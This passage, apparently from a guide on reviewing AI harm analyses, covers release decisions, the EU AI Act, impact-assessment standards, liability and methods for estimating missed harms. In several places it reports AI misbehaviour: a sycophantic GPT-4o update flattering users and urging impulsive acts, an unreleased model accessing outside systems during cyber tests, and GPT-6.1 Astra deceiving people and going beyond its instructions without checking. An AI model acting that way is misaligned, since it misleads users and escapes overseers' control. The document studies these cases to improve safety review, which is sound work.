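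Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger protections. The decision depended on whether those protections were good enough, which is harder for an outsider to judge than whether the model can break into a computer.

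A review just before release comes too late for some risks. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during the company's own cyber tests. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August under new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Each company was judging its own models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

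OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise separates research, internal use and public release, with safeguards for each. A small team can apply the same principle with little effort. The clinic's staff trial should need its own approval, because receptionists will be sending the assistant's drafts to real patients.

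### When testers feel that something is off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had noticed the problem by Sunday and started to restore the old version on Monday.

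OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the update, the automated test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

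The user trial was a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, and users tend to give high ratings to a model that flatters them. Reviewers can guard against this by asking whether each favourable result would have looked any worse if the harm were real.

The testers' doubts also had little formal weight. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It has since promised to let deception or invented facts block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. This is a sensible response to one bad case, but testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how many. A small team could adopt a milder rule and delay a release over a vague objection only until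 somebody has tried to turn it into a test.

Seventeen months later, a model's behaviour did block a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

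The cancellation is consistent with the 2025 promise, and OpenAI probably gave something up by making it. But OpenAI might have cancelled without the promise, because an agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a more obvious danger than a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI also set the standard and took the measurements itself, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

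Reviewers also need to check the reasons behind a favourable conclusion. Suppose a developer correctly reports that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but mainly because the model isn't capable enough. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would approve the report, even though that reason may not hold for a more capable model. The clinic could make the same mistake after its staff trial. If no patient comes to harm while a receptionist reads every draft, she may have caught the bad ones, so the trial would be weak evidence that the assistant can safely send its own replies.

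### Automating the review

Thorough reviews take time, and a large company may launch thousands of features a year. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

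Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. There is a good case for this, because software applies rules consistently and specialists who no longer read routine forms have more time for difficult products. However, the documents suggested that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including risks to young people. Former employees told NPR that product teams are not experts in privacy, that the company judges them on how quickly they launch, and that earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed treated their templates in much the same way.

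In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that it needed fewer people in some areas because it had more automated controls. The cuts suggest that the plan went ahead, but they don't show whether the reviews got better or worse.

Microsoft also automates part of its process, but mainly to decide which requirements apply, and it says it has added quality checks. The danger in both systems is that the sorting can miss a harm. If no question on the form would reveal it, the product gets a low-risk label and no specialist sees it.

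A company can measure this by sending a random sample of automatically approved products to human reviewers. Suppose it has approved 2,000 products, and the reviewers check 100 of them and find nothing wrong. By the clinic's rule of thumb for its prescription tests, up to 3 percent of the approvals, or 60 products, could still be mistakes. That may be acceptable for changes to the colour of a button but not for features that children use.

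### What the law requires

For many AI products, no law specifically requires a harm analysis. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The Act's list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The clinic's assistant does something close to that when it sorts urgent messages from routine ones, so it might be high-risk if the clinic were in the EU. It might also count as a medical device. The clinic would need a lawyer to settle both questions.

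Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and consider whether the system is likely to affect children and other vulnerable people. The developer must continue this work for as long as the system is in use, and must judge the residual risk acceptable.

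"Reasonably foreseeable" covers only some of what a team can imagine. A chain of four unlikely events may not qualify, but a grandson ordering painkillers from his grandmother's account is easy to foresee, because receptionists already see relatives using each other's accounts.

Article 27 applies to some of the organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. They describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the authority that supervises the market. A clinic that built and used its own assistant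 could have duties under both articles.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many guides still give only the original date, so a developer should check the current text of the Act.

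The rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most powerful models. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are similar to the risks in the frontier frameworks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Microsoft says its image generator was among the first models released under the code.

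California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar focus to the code's safety chapter, and both cover little that is relevant to a clinic. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

### Voluntary standards

Teams that want a method, or proof for their customers that they followed one, can choose from several standards.

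| Document | What it offers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 27 | Duties to manage risk and assess effects on rights | Binding for the high-risk systems and users they cover |
| EU code of practice | A way to show compliance for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on people and society, and how to document the result | Voluntary |
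| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) from the American standards institute | Voluntary |
| HUDERIA (2024) | A method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from the Council of Europe | Voluntary |

A voluntary standard can become compulsory for a team if a customer writes it into a contract or the team's employer adopts it. Microsoft, for example, organises its whole programme around NIST's four functions. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two companies can follow its framework and make opposite decisions about the same product.

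HUDERIA is the most distinctive of the three because it starts from people's rights. It grew out of a proposal written at the Alan Turing Institute, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). In the proposal, a team first answers questions about the system and its setting. Simple rules then turn the answers into a report that gives a provisional risk level and lists what the team should do next. The team decides how far to involve the people affected, and works with them to assess the effects on their rights. Finally, it builds an assurance case. In the version that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, this fourth part is a mitigation plan instead.

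Leslie and colleagues also have the team arrange access to remedy, so that people can have a wrong corrected. The clinic's analysis doesn't include anything like this yet. A patient whose message waited all weekend doesn't know that software sorted it, whom to complain to, or whether anyone can change the result.

The proposal's weakness is its size. The template for the first risk analysis alone runs to more than 100 pages, which a ministry might manage but a clinic could not. A clinic would be better off using Microsoft's much shorter form and adding a section on remedies.

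### Whether it is dangerous to write harms down

Some companies worry, with reason, that a list of possible harms will help anyone who sues them. In American lawsuits, plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents, and a risk register that described a patient's death before it happened would help persuade a jury.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Crash tests had shown Ford that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that managers had decided against inexpensive fixes. Ford was punished because it knew about the danger and did not fix it. If it had run the same tests and then moved or shielded the tank, the records would have helped its defence.

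Keeping no records is also a weak defence. In a negligence case, a court generally asks what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so a company can be liable for a harm it never considered. Keeping no records will soon be riskier in the EU, where new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. The rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court will presume that the product was defective.

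Some laws give companies a direct incentive to look for harms. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself against the state by showing that it discovered a violation through its own testing. It can also use this defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance or another recognised framework.

On balance, it is therefore better to write harms down, provided that the team acts on them. The most dangerous record is a harm rated severe with nothing written after it. For every serious entry, the clinic should record what it did or why it did nothing, who decided, and when. It should also keep guesses apart from findings, so that nobody can later present a brainstormed idea as something the clinic knew.

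Lawyers sometimes suggest that a team send its analysis only to them, because the law often protects confidential legal advice. This makes sense for a question such as whether the assistant is a medical device, but restricting the risk register in this way would defeat its purpose, because the receptionist needs to read about the harms to watch for them.

### The clinic's decision

The invented clinic has no office of responsible AI. Its patient safety expert helped write up the risks, so she would be checking her own work if she reviewed the analysis. The owners ask a doctor from another practice to review it, and agree to make the final decision themselves. Before anyone sees the results, the owners write down three conditions for release. The assistant must recognise every one of 300 new urgent messages, the nurse must catch the made-up emergencies in her queue as reliably as she did before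 the extra alarms, and the pharmacist must confirm in writing what she checks.

The nurse's and the pharmacist's checks are fine, but the assistant misses two of the 300 messages. The product manager points out that this is much better than the old rate of 3 percent and proposes releasing the assistant on time. The owners refuse, because they set the condition when none of them knew who would benefit from relaxing it. After fixing the fault, the engineer will need 300 new messages, which take about six weeks to arrive.

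The visiting doctor also asks the staff whether anything bothers them that isn't on the form. A receptionist says that the drafts "sound a bit cheerful". No test covers this, so the doctor reads 100 drafts. In nine, the assistant tells a patient that a symptom is probably nothing to worry about. The receptionist had been deleting the sentence each time without mentioning it. The team adds a constraint that the assistant must never reassure anyone about a symptom. The owners decide to limit the first month after launch to 500 patients.

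## Judging whether the analysis was good enough

A reviewer can easily check that every box in a harm analysis is filled in. It is harder to judge whether the analysis was good, partly because people mean four different things by "good". The reviewer should ask about each meaning separately, because a team can find a harm, understand it perfectly and still release the product unchanged.

| Question | Where the clinic could look | How the answer could mislead |
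|---|---|---|
| Did the analysis find the harms that matter? | A second team's list, and the clinic's old complaints | A long list of trivial harms looks thorough |
| Did the team understand them? | Ask a receptionist what could happen to an urgent message and what she would do | She may repeat the note beside her screen without being able to act on it |
| Did the system change? | Compare the first design with the current one | The change may not work |
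| Did fewer people get hurt? | Count urgent messages that waited too long, before and after | Patients may have stopped writing |

Most research addresses only the first question, because it is by far the easiest to study. Researchers can give volunteers a description of a product, count the harms they list, and rate those harms themselves, without building anything. But longer lists score higher on the count, and the raters often disagree. To answer the last question, researchers would need similar products built with and without an analysis, and enough users and time for people to get hurt. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, add that even if safety improved after an analysis, it would be difficult to separate the analysis's effect from that of other changes.

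### A classroom test of three templates

By 2023, governments and companies had published several impact assessment templates, usually without public evidence that they worked. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tried three of them with 38 university students in an AI ethics course. The three templates came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US Chief Information Officers Council.

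The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. In an 80-minute class on Zoom, each team filled in one template for an imaginary product, a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams learned that it would interview job applicants, and the other half learned that users could choose its purpose. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

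| Average rating out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts for dealing with the problems | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Some raised concerns that nobody had mentioned beforehand, including job losses, and more students than before suggested ways to address a problem.

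The wording of the templates clearly influenced the students. Five who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody who used the other forms did. Only the American form had a question about children under 18, and several of the students who filled it in then worried about children. A reviewer should therefore expect to find the harms mentioned in a template in almost any analysis that uses it, and look harder for harms the template leaves out.

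The students also had complaints. Several could not interpret the risk score that the Canadian form calculated. One noticed that the form often had questions about whether a procedure existed but set no requirements for what it should contain.

The study had no comparison group that only discussed the product for the same amount of time, so we can't tell how much the templates contributed. Some students might have changed their answers without the templates. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe the results as preliminary. The study is also partly out of date, since Canada has revised its form and Microsoft has changed its procedure.

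Later experiments recruited practitioners and made better comparisons, but they mostly stayed with the first question. AI LEGO and Farsight counted and rated harms, while Tang and colleagues had people rate the plans they had made with RiskLens. The follow-up to the sticky stories did ask whether products had changed, but only nine people replied.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

An obvious test is to compare a team's list with what later goes wrong. Hospitals have come closest to doing this. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared 22 reported incidents involving two antibiotics with the failures that hospital teams had identified using FMEA. The teams had thought of the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, an ordinary kind of failure. The teams' likelihood scores also had little to do with how often staff reported each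 failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that an FMEA at a British radiotherapy centre failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

Incident reports leave out the failures that a team foresaw and prevented, so a team that prevented everything it foresaw would have foreseen none of the reported incidents. Missing more than a third of incidents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the analysis was poor.

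The comparison is more useful for improving the list. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a trial in which staff reported incidents through software linked to their FMEA. Over 15 months, the reports helped analysts find 16 possible failures they had overlooked.

There is much less evidence about AI. Nobody appears to have checked which of the harms predicted in the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements occurred, or to have systematically checked the predictions that AI companies make before releasing their models. Two large studies are closely related, but they don't establish whether such predictions were accurate.

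*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors, sorting both into the same 24 kinds of risk. Companies registered with the American securities regulator must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. In 45 percent of cases, the company had disclosed that kind of risk before the incident. In half, the company did not disclose it before the incident or in its next regular filing.

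Companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 62 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company disclosed no risk of that kind in its filings.

These filings show what companies thought investors needed to know, so a company may have foreseen a harm and left it out. The method is also lenient, because a general sentence about AI can count as a warning, and a company that mentioned all 24 kinds of risk would get a perfect score. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but this may only mean that companies now mention more kinds of risk.

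*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers list in model cards, the descriptions they publish with their models, with the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use, such as fraud, made up 4 percent of the listed risks but 22 percent of the recorded harms. Bias and toxic content made up 44 percent of the listed risks and 27 percent of the recorded harms. Developers probably pay too little attention to misuse, but the researchers compared overall shares without matching each model to its own incidents, and the database depends on what journalists choose to report.

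A company could learn more by checking an old copy of its risk register whenever something goes wrong and noting whether the harm was listed, how the team had rated it and what the team had done about it.

### Hindsight and luck

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This *hindsight bias* makes reviewers too harsh after an accident. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant for a dentist's number because his jaw aches, and dies of a heart attack that night. Everyone at the inquiry knows that the jaw pain was the important detail and wonders how the team missed it. They don't see the hundreds of other complaints that seemed just as harmless and turned out to be. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that new harms are hard to foresee even when they seem predictable afterwards.

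Some omissions are still faults after allowing for hindsight bias. Jaw pain is a known symptom of a heart attack, and a nurse might well have mentioned it if the team had asked her for a list. The reviewer can check by giving the original description of the assistant to a few nurses who haven't heard about the death and seeing whether any of them mentions jaw pain.

A team can also judge an analysis before anything goes wrong by comparing it with what people in the field already know. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* applied this standard to method statements, the written plans for doing a job on a building site. On three British projects, at most 6.7 percent of the plans identified every hazard they should have. Plans for a nuclear project did best, identifying about 90 percent of the hazards.

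When nothing has gone wrong, reviewers are more likely to judge the analysis too kindly. The clinic intends to offer its assistant to 500 patients in the first month. If they send 1,000 messages, about ten will be urgent. Even if the assistant still missed 3 percent of urgent messages, as it did in the original test, it would have a 74 percent chance of missing none of the ten (0.97¹⁰). If it missed only 1 percent, the chance would be 90 percent. A month with no missed urgent messages is likely either way, so the owners would learn very little from one.

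The same goes for testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have few resources or limited access.

Patients may also be harmed without the clinic hearing about it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that some harms are too private or too diffuse for anyone to report, and recommends surveys, as well as data from the companies that run the systems. The clinic could call 50 patients whose messages the assistant had marked as routine and ask what happened next.

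The number of incidents can also rise while a system gets safer to use. In the framework's case study of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated number of incidents rose, but use grew faster, so the harm per use appeared to fall. The clinic already tracks the share of urgent messages that the assistant misses, but it also needs to know what share the receptionists used to miss to tell whether the assistant has made patients safer.

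### Estimating what everyone missed

A reviewer can sometimes estimate how many harms nobody listed. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in a similar way, using a method called *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose two teams analyse the same AI system separately. One lists 20 harms, the other lists 15, and ten are on both lists, so together they know of 25. The second team found ten of the first team's 20 harms, which is half. If it also found half of all the harms, its 15 must be half the total:

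estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Since the teams know of 25, they have probably missed about five.

Software engineers use capture-recapture to decide whether to inspect a document again after several people have checked it for faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction in the field to 1992. It found that most of the field's research had evaluated the statistical models, and that the field still needed reports of practical experience.

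The British Ministry of Defence had an unusual chance to try this method on hazards, because two companies competing for a contract had separately analysed the same proposed equipment. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report that partway through, the companies had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. Those counts give an estimated total of 67.5 hazards, of which the companies had found 56 between them. By the end, they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then about 47, and they had found 46.

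Some of this was probably progress, but it is odd that the estimated total fell by 20 when the equipment had to meet the same requirements. A different auditor matched the lists the second time, and the estimate depends heavily on which hazards count as the same. In the example with 30 harms, a stricter reader who accepted only eight matches would estimate 37.5.

The calculation also assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. Suppose the system in the example could also cause 20 harms to people who telephone, and neither team thought about those people. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 50. Teams that think alike tend to list the same obvious harms, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. This could happen to two teams that asked the same language model for ideas, even if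 they never met. Teams with very different expertise can have too little overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

In practice, the estimates are usually too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on documents with known faults, which NASA software professionals had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some faults being harder to find than others, and their typical error was between 5 and 16 percent. A company with only two teams should therefore read an estimate of 30 as "probably at least 30".

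Two teams can both miss many hazards, as Potts and colleagues showed in a study at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a blood thinner. Two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, used different methods and identified 61 and 72 hazards. Fewer than half the hazards on either list appeared on the other, and none of the 12 most serious hazards on the longer list had a full match on the shorter one. Counting partial matches as half, the researchers estimated a total of 190 hazards, which would leave about 80 that neither group had found.

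Even 190 may be too low, because both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram, which covered only what the service controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the service took blood samples. They also said little about communication with patients' other doctors, a key problem already found in investigations of real incidents. One group raised whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the method.

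The estimate doesn't measure how serious the missing harms are, so five missing harms could be five annoyances or five deaths. It is still useful for deciding whether to keep looking. If two similar teams find only a few of the same harms, the company should bring in a third team, preferably one that includes different kinds of people.

### Signs of a poor analysis

Most reviewers won't have a second team, but they can recognise a poor analysis from the document and a few short conversations.

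| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The stakeholders are all users | Look for somebody who never uses the product but could still be hurt by it |
| The harms would fit any product | Put another product's name in the sentence and see whether it still makes sense |
| Every harm has a medium rating | Ask which one would be bad enough to delay the release |
| No mitigation changed the design | Ask what the product would have done before the analysis that it doesn't do now |
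| No harm has a named owner | Ask who will work on it this week |
| The document is dated after the team fixed the design | Compare the date of the first version with the date of the main design decisions |

Generic descriptions of harm are very common. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, but about 85 percent of those sections contained no real information about risks, mostly because developers had left the template's instructions in place. One risk that developers did describe was that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models", which is too vague to test or fix.

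If the product is already in use, the reviewer can also check whether the analysis changed after something went wrong. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk disclosures to mention the particular technology, product or harm.

Any one of these signs proves little on its own. A simple product may really have only minor harms, and a careful team may have designed out the worst ones before it started the document. A team that knows what reviewers look for can also add a bystander and vary its ratings in ten minutes. Faking a design change is much harder, because the engineers would have to remember making it.

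At the invented clinic, the visiting doctor applies these checks to the risk register. Most of the entries pass, and the engineer can explain why the assistant no longer requests blood thinners. But the entry about the girl whose parents find out that she takes a contraceptive pill still reads "Ask someone who works with teenagers". Nobody has asked, and the entry has no name or date beside it.
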